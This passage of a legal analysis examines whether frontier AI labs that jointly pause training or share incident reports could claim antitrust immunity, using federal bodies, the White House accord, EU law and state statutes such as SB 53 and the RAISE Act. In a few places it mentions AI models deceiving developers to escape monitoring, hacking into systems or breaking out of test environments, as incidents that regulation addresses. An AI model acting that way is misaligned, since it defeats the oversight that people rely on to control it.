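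Firms can reduce but not eliminate the risk that O'Connor described. Under a negative option, they act on an official's silence and have to prove later that the silence was a decision. If a state instead requires written approval, with reasons, before a joint arrangement takes effect, the firms have a record to show a court. But they have to wait for the approval, which would matter to labs that wanted to respond quickly to a dangerous model.

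A state also needs someone who can judge what it approves. Alito wrote that North Carolina could make its dental board less self-interested by filling it with accountants, but that the accountants would know little about dentistry. Kennedy's solution was to keep the dentists and put a disinterested official above them. That official has to review the substance of their decisions, so needs enough expertise to disagree with them. A state can find a retired dentist or a professor of dentistry for this. It would have more trouble in a new field such as frontier AI, where many of the people who understand the technology work for the companies that want to cooperate.

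## Whether any national AI oversight body has the powers implied immunity requires

Federal scientists test new frontier AI models before release, and in September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. A lab sued over a pause or over sharing information about incidents would cite this involvement to seek dismissal. The Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments from a health insurer that followed a planning body's advice and from oil companies that said federal officials had encouraged them.

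### Advice and tacit approval

By the early 1970s, Congress worried that the country had too many hospital beds and that patients were paying for the empty ones. The National Health Planning and Resources Development Act of 1974 created a network of local planning bodies. The one in Kansas City, a private nonprofit corporation with federal funding, found a surplus of beds and announced that it would not approve any more. But it could not stop hospitals from adding beds, because Congress had given the local bodies no regulatory power over them.

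National Gerimedical Hospital opened in 1978 without seeking the planners' approval. Blue Cross, a nonprofit insurer, therefore refused to accept it as a participating hospital, though every other acute-care hospital in the area participated. Blue Cross paid participating hospitals directly for the full cost of care. For care elsewhere, it paid the patient only 80 percent of the cost. The new hospital sued under the Sherman Act, and two lower courts found Blue Cross immune, reasoning that the planners could not achieve their goals if the firms that helped them risked antitrust liability.

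In *National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross* (1981), a unanimous Supreme Court reversed. No government body had ordered or approved the refusal. The planners had not formally asked for it, and Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a request would have been only advice. Congress expected the planners to work by persuasion, so immunity for insurers that enforced their advice would have given that advice more force than Congress intended. The 1974 act provided for state agencies with real power over hospital construction, but Missouri had not yet set one up.

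Blue Cross also argued more broadly that, because Congress had found that competition worked badly in health care, it may have meant to protect everything firms did in response to the planning process. Powell thought this had "some force" but refused such a blanket exemption, as the Court had in shipping and electric power. Even when Congress finds that competition does harm in an industry, that finding does not by itself suspend antitrust law there. Labs that argue for immunity on the ground that racing to build AI is dangerous would get the same answer.

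The oil companies had a stronger claim to official support. In early 1935 the major companies organized a program to buy surplus gasoline from small refiners that had nowhere to store it and were pulling down the market price by selling it cheaply. Each major was assigned to particular refiners. When the government prosecuted the majors for price fixing, their lawyers told the jury that Harold Ickes, the Interior Secretary and administrator of the industry's code, had requested and authorized the program.

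The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, in force when the program began, could have protected the companies. It allowed an industry to write a code of conduct, which gained an antitrust exemption if the president approved it. The companies never obtained that approval for their buying program. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co., Inc.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they would have had no immunity even if government employees had known of the program and "winked at" or "tacitly approved" it. The Court reasoned that Congress had specified how to obtain immunity, and that allowing any other method would let "virtual volunteers" set national policy. The trial judge had therefore been right to exclude evidence of official encouragement offered to justify the program.

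Justice William Douglas, who had left the SEC a year earlier, wrote the *Socony-Vacuum* opinion. He said approval would not have outlasted the Recovery Act, which ended in June 1935, while the companies kept buying into 1936. In a footnote, he observed that when Congress lifts the Sherman Act's ban, it typically requires designated officials to review and approve the firms' conduct. One of his examples was the Maloney Act, under which the SEC supervised NASD.

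### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and publishes guidance. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025.

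CAISI's role comes from Commerce Secretary Lutnick rather than from a statute regulating AI developers. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said Lutnick had designated the center as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, joint research and best practices. In 2020, Congress told NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks, but it specified that the framework should be voluntary.

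CAISI has to negotiate with developers to examine their models, whereas the SEC could order an exchange to change its rules. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

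By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do, and experts from other agencies take part in the testing. The government may therefore learn about a dangerous capability before a lab's competitors do. But NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a model could help design a pathogen, it could warn the developer, but the developer would decide whether to delay the release, because nothing in the arrangement NIST describes lets CAISI order a delay.

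The agreements also "support information-sharing", in NIST's phrase, but NIST was describing a relationship between each developer and the government. A developer that reports a failed test to CAISI is not agreeing on anything with a competitor, so antitrust law does not threaten that sharing. This weakens the argument a lab might make that an incident exchange among developers carries out the agreements.

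The White House has a separate review process under an executive order of June 2, 2026. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on September 9, a group of AI policy advocates described the framework for reviewing frontier systems as voluntary, objected that the process was confidential and urged him to publish the framework. Secrecy would also make it harder for a lab to claim immunity, because a judge cannot easily find that antitrust law conflicts with a confidential framework.

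### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safety controls that companies should establish:

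- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of them.

A company can do all four by itself. According to Mascellino, the companies also promised to meet regularly to work out safety standards. This is the promise that matters for antitrust law, because it has competitors working together at the government's request.

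Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a White House task force that deals with the companies under the accord. He ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, where he had the kind of power over an industry that the task force lacks. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in January 2025, is one of the vice chairs. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had formally adopted a charter by mid-October.

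The accord contained no dates until the task force met the companies on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

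The commitments remain voluntary, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

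Those remarks would weaken a lab's claim to immunity. In *Otter Tail*, the Supreme Court told judges to hesitate before finding antitrust law displaced where firms act on business judgment rather than regulatory coercion, and the administration has publicly chosen business judgment. Self-policing can support immunity, as it did for NASD, but Congress had provided for NASD by statute and the SEC could reject or rewrite its rules. Clayton's task force can ask the companies to change a standard they have agreed on, but the accord gives it no power to compel them.

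### The FTC's consumer-protection power

The Federal Trade Commission can issue binding orders to AI companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can investigate a company, demand documents, and order it to stop a practice, and a company that violates a final order faces civil penalties. In 2024 the FTC announced a group of cases about deceptive AI claims, including one against a company that sold a "robot lawyer", and in 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions.

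This power could also give the accord some indirect force. If a lab advertises that an independent auditor checks its models, and no auditor does, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, much as it has treated broken privacy promises. The lab could then face a federal order over a commitment it made voluntarily.

That order would still not support implied immunity, because it would only require one company to keep its own promise, which the company could do without agreeing on anything with a competitor. The FTC doesn't license models, set capability limits or approve cooperation among labs. It also enforces antitrust law, so it would be strange to infer from its authority that antitrust law no longer applies. The FTC Act, passed in 1914, removes any doubt by stating that it does not alter or repeal the antitrust laws. The Telecommunications Act's savings clause also names antitrust law.

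Section 5 of the FTC Act covers most American businesses, from car dealers to software companies. If the FTC's general power over a firm implied immunity for that firm's agreements with its rivals, little would be left of the Sherman Act.

### The four factors applied

The next table assesses each federal body on the four factors Breyer drew from the 1975 securities cases, with the SEC in the first row for comparison.

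| Body | Authority to supervise the joint conduct | Use of that authority | Risk of conflict with antitrust law | Conduct within the area a regulatory statute governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC in *Credit Suisse* | Could permit or forbid almost everything underwriters did | Detailed rules and enforcement cases | High: a fine line separated permitted from forbidden conversations | Yes, the sale of new shares |
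| CAISI | None; tests models with the developer's consent | None to use, despite more than 40 evaluations | None: its findings bind nobody | No |
| White House task force | None; the accord is voluntary | Sets deadlines without penalties | Low: it encourages joint meetings but requires no restraint | No statute, though the accord covers safety controls in training |
| FTC | Can challenge joint conduct but not approve it | Acts case by case against individual companies | None: the FTC Act preserves antitrust law | No; its power covers business in general |

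Suppose CAISI tests a new model and finds that it can take over a computer network without help. CAISI tells the developer, which notifies its rivals under a pause agreement, and all of them stop training similar models. Subscribers then sue. The labs would say, correctly, that they had acted on a government finding. But CAISI could not have ordered the halt, or ended it if the labs, to save money on computing, had continued it for a year after fixing the problem. In *NASD*, the SEC could have vetoed the funds' restrictions at any time, so its inaction implied that it accepted them. CAISI's inaction would not support that inference, because it has no power to veto a pause.

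The labs' position would closely resemble Blue Cross's, because they too would be private firms enforcing an advisory body's finding. The labs would be worse off in one respect, since Congress had at least instructed the health planners to seek help from private organizations.

The subscribers' suit also would not put the labs under contradictory demands. The accord commits each company to controls, audits and board oversight, and a lab can do all of this while deciding for itself when to stop training. Antitrust law forbids only the agreement to stop together, which no federal body requires. On the fourth factor, Breyer asked whether the conduct lay within the area of the market that a regulatory *statute* governs. There is no such statute for frontier AI, though the labs could argue that the accord expressly covers training.

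The incident exchange has a somewhat stronger case for immunity. The accord addresses models that break into systems, which many of the reports would describe, and companies that meet to set safety standards will naturally want to discuss their accidents. The labs could also use Breyer's point about juries, since jurors might mistake a safety warning for a hint about a delayed launch.

In *Credit Suisse*, though, the Court was protecting conversations that the SEC encouraged. No federal agency has ruled on what an AI incident report may contain. The companies could write such a rule themselves at one of their meetings, but, as in Silver's case, no official could review how they applied it, for instance if they used it to cut off a smaller lab.

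*National Gerimedical* weighs against a lab that argues CAISI's tests, the task force's deadlines and the FTC's orders together amount to pervasive regulation. Congress had built a far more elaborate structure for hospitals, with federal guidelines, local planners and state agencies, and immunity still failed when the part with real power was missing. CAISI and the task force are advisory, the FTC is a general consumer-protection agency, and combining them does not create a power over joint conduct that none of them has alone.

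### Whether a government invitation is enough

A lab's lawyers would probably build their case on a footnote in *National Gerimedical*, where the Court emphasized that it was not ruling out immunity in other circumstances. If a planning body under the 1974 health planning act (NHPRDA) had expressly advocated some kind of cost-saving cooperation among hospitals, the Court wrote, immunity might be "necessary to make the [NHPRDA] work". The federal government opposed Blue Cross in the case but also told the Court that some activities had to be immune for the planners to do their job. In 1978, a congressman said on the House floor that the law could not be implemented if hospitals that voluntarily worked with the planners faced antitrust suits.

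The incident exchange fits that footnote better than Blue Cross's refusal did. The president asked the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards, and they would need to share incident reports to write sensible ones. If every meeting could lead to a treble-damages suit, their lawyers would stop engineers from attending, and the accord would produce six separate sets of internal rules. The labs would argue that a lawsuit punishes them for doing what the government asked and frustrates a national safety policy.

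One reply is that Congress did not enact the accord behind that policy. Implied immunity depends on what Congress intended when it passed a later statute, and the footnote was about making an act of Congress work. A president can tell the Justice Department not to sue, but he cannot repeal part of the Sherman Act by signing a document with the companies it covers. In *Otter Tail*, the Court had already refused to let officials grant immunity through a government contract, and the accord isn't even an enforceable contract. Its signers recognized that their commitments were not law, since they agreed that it might eventually make sense to codify them.

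The request was also narrower than the labs would need. Amodei had publicly asked for an antitrust waiver 17 days before the signing, but none of the accord's four layers of controls provides one. The layers cover how each company monitors its own models and set no capability ceiling or common pace, so a pause agreement would go well beyond the request. Exchanging technical incident reports would be closer to the request, but companies can do that without revealing launch dates or promising to stop work, and the exchange has a fair chance of surviving the rule of reason. A judge following *Silver* would allow immunity only to the minimum extent necessary, and would have trouble finding it necessary for such an exchange.

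*Socony-Vacuum* addresses the rest of the argument. The oil companies said that officials had wanted their program and that it served the aims of a federal recovery law. That law allowed the president to approve the program, but the companies lost because he had not done so. The labs have the president's signature, but no statute gives that signature any antitrust effect.

The accord now covers all four defendants in *Buist*, but the plaintiffs sued 11 days before it was signed, so it could not have authorized the agreement they allege.

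The invitation makes a federal prosecution of the labs much less likely, and under the rule of reason it would help them show that they met for safety reasons. The administration could also tell the court that a private suit would harm its policy. But similar support didn't save Otter Tail, which lost in the Supreme Court even though the Federal Power Commission backed it. Firmer protection would have to come from Congress, where members have proposed several bills that would create a federal AI regulator.

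### Why foreign law works differently

Labs also deal with oversight bodies abroad. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests frontier models and publishes research on their risks. The government launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and said then that it was not a regulator, so it is closer to CAISI than to the SEC.

Even if Parliament gave the institute extensive powers over AI companies, the four *Credit Suisse* factors would not apply, because implied immunity rests on an act of Congress. Parliament cannot change an American statute, expressly or by implication. The Sherman Act also covers agreements made abroad that are meant to affect American customers and do affect them, so it would still apply to a pause that Google DeepMind negotiated in London.

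The Supreme Court addressed foreign regulation in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). The plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurance companies, of conspiring to restrict the coverage available to American businesses. The reinsurers replied that Parliament comprehensively regulated their market and that their conduct was lawful under British law. The British government supported them. The Court let the case proceed, by five votes to four, because British law did not require the alleged conduct and the reinsurers could therefore have obeyed both countries' laws.

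In *Credit Suisse*, the risk of jury error counted as a conflict even if the banks could have obeyed both laws. Under *Hartford Fire*, however, a defendant relying on foreign law has a conflict only if it is impossible to obey both laws.

### The foreign sovereign compulsion defense

American courts protect firms that a foreign government has ordered to restrain trade, under the foreign sovereign compulsion defense. The leading case is *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc.* (1970), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. Interamerican had spent heavily to modify a refinery in Bayonne, New Jersey, which it planned to run on Venezuelan crude oil. It finished the work on January 18, 1960, and received its first shipment eight days later. The oil companies that held the Venezuelan concessions then stopped supplying it.

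Interamerican sued the companies for an illegal boycott. The companies showed that Venezuelan officials had forbidden them to supply Interamerican, and the court ruled for them. It reasoned that when a government compels a trade practice, firms there have no choice but to obey, and their acts become in effect the government's own. The court also found no evidence that the companies had brought about the ban themselves.

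A government's permission or approval does not amount to compulsion. In *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide* (1962), a Canadian subsidiary of Union Carbide had bought vanadium, a metal used in steel, as the Canadian government's exclusive wartime purchasing agent. The Supreme Court refused to protect the subsidiary because no Canadian law or official had directed it to shut out a competitor. The same year, a federal court in New York ruled against Swiss watchmakers who had agreed to limit exports of watch parts and technology. The Swiss government had approved the agreement but had not required it, so it was still a private agreement.

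In 2017, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on when they will accept the foreign sovereign compulsion defense. They look for an order that a foreign government gave in its governmental capacity and backed with penal or other severe sanctions. Normally, the firm must also be able to carry out the order entirely within that government's territory. The agencies will not recognize the defense for compelled conduct that takes place in the United States. The guidelines do not bind private plaintiffs or courts, but they draw on decided cases.

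The outcome of a more recent dispute depended on what a foreign rule required. American buyers accused Chinese makers of vitamin C of fixing export prices, and China's commerce ministry told the court that it had required them to coordinate. The buyers won a judgment of about $147 million. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that American judges should give a foreign government's account of its own law respectful consideration but need not accept it. In 2021 the Second Circuit concluded that the Chinese rules did require coordination on prices, and it dismissed the case out of respect for China's authority over its exports.

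### What the EU requires of AI labs

The EU AI Office comes much closer to being a sector regulator than any US federal body. It is part of the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act of 2024. The Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

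These duties are binding, and under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Fines that large would probably satisfy the requirement of a severe penalty.

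The Act imposes its duties on each developer separately. A lab that suffers a serious incident must report it to the authorities, but nothing requires it to send the report to its competitors. If labs also shared their reports with each other, that exchange would be voluntary. The Commission could perhaps achieve some of the same benefit by passing on warnings itself.

The pause agreement has even less support in the Act. If the Commission ordered three labs to withdraw models that had failed a safety evaluation, each would obey on its own. Obeying an order is not an agreement, so none would need a special defense. But if the labs also promised one another to stop training similar models in their American data centers, they would be making an agreement that the Act gives the Commission no power to order. The Justice Department and the FTC also do not accept foreign compulsion as a defense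 for conduct that takes place mainly in the United States, as this pause would.

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which gives developers a recognized way to show that they meet their duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show compliance and may get more questions from the AI Office, but neither is a severe sanction. A court would probably see the code much as the New York court saw the Swiss watch agreement, as something a government favors and firms choose to join.

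The AI Act does not exempt the labs from competition law in Europe either. Its preamble states that it leaves in place the prohibitions in EU competition law, which has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition.

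## Whether state AI laws can shield cooperation among labs

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute that regulates frontier labs, but Congress has not. A lab that cannot point to a federal regulator might therefore claim state-action immunity, which depends on what a state's legislature and officials have decided. The lab would have to show that the state clearly articulated a policy of replacing competition among AI developers and that its officials actively supervise the developers' agreements. But the three legislatures wanted labs to disclose their risks, which each lab can do alone.

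### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

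A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework describes the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and how it reduces the risk. The developer chooses these thresholds itself. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

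Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most of the definition covers events that have already caused serious harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Many near misses that labs would want to discuss in an incident exchange fall outside the definition.

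Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's SB 53. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of SB 53's definitions and duties but adds a registration requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which lists its owners and contacts, and paid its share of the cost of running the program.

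| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who seeks the penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General; the office itself can fine a developer that fails to register |

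Under both statutes, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

New York has begun preparing for January. Its new office has opened registration, and on November 17, 2026, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

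Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe its act as the first to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Of the three laws, only SB 53 was in force during the slowdown that the *Buist* plaintiffs allege.

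### Whether either law displaces competition

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on each developer separately. A lab can publish a framework, follow it and report accidents without speaking to a competitor. Publishing safety plans does not ordinarily reduce competition, so neither law passes the *Phoebe Putney* test. Both legislatures also said that greater transparency can advance competition.

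Each statute also has a savings clause, under which its duties add to those in other laws, including federal antitrust law, and relieve nobody of them. A lab that argued in court that SB 53 had authorized it to join a pause would have to explain why the legislature preserved the antitrust law that forbids one.

The labs could reply that both statutes refer to "industry consensus" best practices and require each large developer to describe how it incorporates them. Competitors can hardly reach a consensus without talking to one another. But the provision concerns each developer's own framework and does not empower any group of developers to set rules for the others. Most industry standards also do not restrict output. For example, labs could agree on a common test for whether a model can help design a pathogen, and each could still decide what to do about the result.

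The truckers in *Southern Motor Carriers* could point to a state commission that regulated their rates. Neither California nor New York has given anyone authority over how capable a model may be or how fast a lab may improve it. A court therefore has no similar policy from which to infer that labs may jointly limit either.

New York's law offers slightly more to labs that want an incident exchange. The office may adopt rules that require further reports or publications, and the statute's examples include "sharing plans and protocols". The passage's punctuation makes its meaning unclear, but the office could perhaps require each lab to disclose how it shares information after an incident. The state would then learn about an exchange, but the rule would not authorize the exchange's members to restrain trade.

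### Why publishing a framework does not make a pause state policy

Suppose three labs agree to a pause, and each copies the agreement into its published framework. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A lab that broke the pause could therefore owe the state a penalty, and the labs might argue that California had adopted the pause as its own policy.

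The same argument failed in *Midcal*, where California enforced private wine prices that no official had examined. No official would examine the labs' capability ceiling either. The state would also have less control over the labs than it had over the wine sellers in *Midcal*, because a developer may change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

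California does not require developers to submit their frameworks for approval. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to reject a framework or change agreements among labs. New York's office can require labs to submit their frameworks, but it cannot veto them either. Under *Ticor*, even a veto power would not help shield the labs from antitrust liability unless officials actually considered using it.

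Copying the pause into the frameworks might even hurt the labs. Identical passages on three companies' websites, with the same ceiling and the same test, would help a plaintiff argue that the companies had reached an agreement.

The incident exchange also fails both requirements, though the labs would have less need for immunity there. If a lab discovers that one of its models has deceived its monitors in a way both statutes cover, it must tell California within 15 days and, from January 2027, New York within 72 hours. These reports, like those to CAISI, raise no antitrust problem. But sending a copy to rivals is the lab's own choice, and no official checks whether that copy mentions a delayed launch.

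State offices in California and New York must publish anonymized, aggregated information about these incidents every year, starting in January 2027 in California and in 2028 in New York. Those summaries may arrive too late to help a lab whose model has the same fault as another lab's. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then spot a pattern across several labs and warn each of them, without any lab having to show its files to a competitor.

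### California's private verification bodies

California's SB 813 originally came closer to the self-regulation that the SEC supervises. Senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 version would have let the state's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Developers would have gained civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* adds that the Attorney General could have designated industry consortia for three-year terms. The Office of Sen. McNerney described the private standards as voluntary.

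That civil immunity would have protected a developer from claims by people its model had harmed, but not from a subscriber's federal antitrust suit over a pause. Under *Parker*, the legislature could not have blocked such a suit just by adding a sentence that authorized the pause.

If the state had designated a consortium of labs, and the consortium had refused to certify any model above a capability ceiling, developers would have had a strong reason to stay below the ceiling, since a more capable model would have exposed them to more lawsuits. If labs controlled the consortium, *North Carolina Dental* would have required the state to actively supervise it for antitrust immunity to apply, and choosing a certifier every three years would not have been enough. The bill would have needed to require a disinterested official to approve each standard and review refusals to certify, and to state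 clearly that the legislature was letting the body limit competition.

By early 2026, the bill called for a new state AI commission to designate these bodies. The California Legislature's analysis of that version lists "multistakeholder" partnerships among the eligible bodies, so labs might still have helped run one. A commission with its own experts could have provided the supervision that *North Carolina Dental* requires, if it had power over the bodies' standards as well as their designation.

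Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates no commission and no civil immunity. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that must have proven expertise in AI risk and be independent of the companies they assess. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that meets the standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

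SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from rival AI companies and help it identify standards. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects the engineers from antitrust liability for advising the agency. But SB 813 would not protect them if they also agreed privately that their companies would stop training until the agency published its criteria.

A later bill could turn this advisory process into a program that confers immunity, but it would have to expressly authorize the joint restraints and require the agency to rule on each one. Illinois would need to add similar provisions to its audit law. Labs there could adopt the single-auditor design that Felstead examined, in which a failed test triggers a stop. Illinois requires the audit, but it has not adopted the stop as state policy, and no official would review the auditor's decision to trigger it.

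### A state law modeled on hospital mergers

Several states have designed hospital-merger laws to meet both *Midcal* requirements. Hospitals apply for a certificate of public advantage, which permits a merger that federal antitrust law might forbid, and the state then regulates the merged hospital. Tennessee's legislature declared that it intended to replace competition among hospitals with regulation, supervise the results and confer state-action immunity.

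In 2018, two competing hospital systems near the border between Tennessee and Virginia merged to form Ballad Health. Both states had to approve the merger. FTC staff opposed it, but the agency did not sue. The states limited Ballad's price increases, required it to spend money on public health and kept the power to act if the merger stopped benefiting the public. A pause agreement among AI labs would also require state officials to continue supervising after they approved it.

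A legislature could adapt this model for frontier labs with a statute along these lines:

1. The legislature names the joint conduct it permits, such as a ceiling on training that lifts when a model passes a safety test. It declares that, for this conduct, the state is replacing competition with regulation.
2. The labs submit their whole agreement, including the test, the ceiling and the rules on who learns of a failed test. The agreement takes effect only when a state office approves it in writing, with reasons, after hearing from customers and smaller developers.
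3. The office employs its own AI engineers, who may not work for a lab or own shares in one. The labs pay for the office but have no vote in it.
4. Officials can change the terms at any time. Each pause expires after 90 days unless they examine the latest test results and renew it.
5. Labs in an incident exchange send their reports to the office, which removes launch dates and other commercial details before passing them on.
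6. The state exempts approved conduct from its own antitrust law, since state-action immunity applies only to the federal one.

The main practical difficulty is speed, because a lab whose model has just broken out of its test environment cannot wait weeks for a hearing. The office could approve a protocol in advance that specifies which test result triggers a halt and how long the halt lasts, then confirm or lift each halt within days. Since *Ticor* left room for rate-of-return formulas, a court might also accept a detailed formula for halts. It would be much less likely to accept one if nobody at the office checked how the labs applied it.

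The state would also need enough expert staff to do the work. New York announced the first full-time hire for its AI office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If an office that small approved pauses without studying the test results, the labs could owe treble damages because of the officials' neglect.

An office that could judge these agreements could probably also decide when labs should pause, so the legislature might prefer to let it order a pause. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a city's rent ceiling against an antitrust challenge because the city had imposed the ceiling on landlords, who had not agreed on it with anyone. Labs that obeyed a similar order to pause would need no immunity. Spangler reports that Hochul has already suggested requiring safeguards such as an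 AI "kill switch". A law that permits joint pauses would be more useful where a state wants the labs to decide when to pause, perhaps because they discover dangerous capabilities first.

Hospital regulation also shows the risk of ending state supervision. North Carolina let two hospitals in Asheville combine under state oversight in the 1990s and repealed the law in 2015. The combined hospital kept its strong local position without the state's limits, and the for-profit chain HCA bought it in 2019. A pause in training is easier to undo than a merger because labs can resume training separately. But labs that have spent months discussing their capabilities may find it easier to coordinate afterwards without the state's permission.

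### The limits of one state's approval

Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). A lab generally trains one model for the whole country, so a ceiling approved by California would also limit the product for subscribers in Texas and Florida, who have no say in California's decision.

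*Parker* supports the labs because the Supreme Court upheld California's raisin program even though growers sold most of their raisins outside the state. The Court also rejected a separate claim that the program interfered with interstate commerce. But California was regulating a crop grown and processed within its borders. It would have a weaker claim to regulate a training run in a Texas data center, even if a company managed it from San Francisco. The Constitution limits a state's power to control business that takes place wholly elsewhere, and a court could decide that California had no authority to approve that part of the pause.

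Other states could also object. Some states' antitrust laws exempt whatever federal law exempts, but elsewhere an attorney general might still sue over a pause that California had approved. If two states approved different ceilings, the labs would have to observe the lower one or make separate models. Ballad needed consent from only two neighboring states, while the labs would want consent from every state whose antitrust law they might violate.

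Congress can remove state-action immunity or preempt the state law on which it depends. Without waiting for Congress, President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by issuing an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge them. Davis Wright Tremaine identified New York's and California's laws as possible prime targets. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had continued to pass AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The group is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but an agency can preempt state law where Congress has given it that power.

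In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have banned state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would clearly cover a state law that authorized labs to agree to stop training. It might not cover one that only supervised the exchange of incident information, since that law would regulate what labs tell one another, not what they develop. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the ban.

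## Whether a new federal AI regulator would bring immunity

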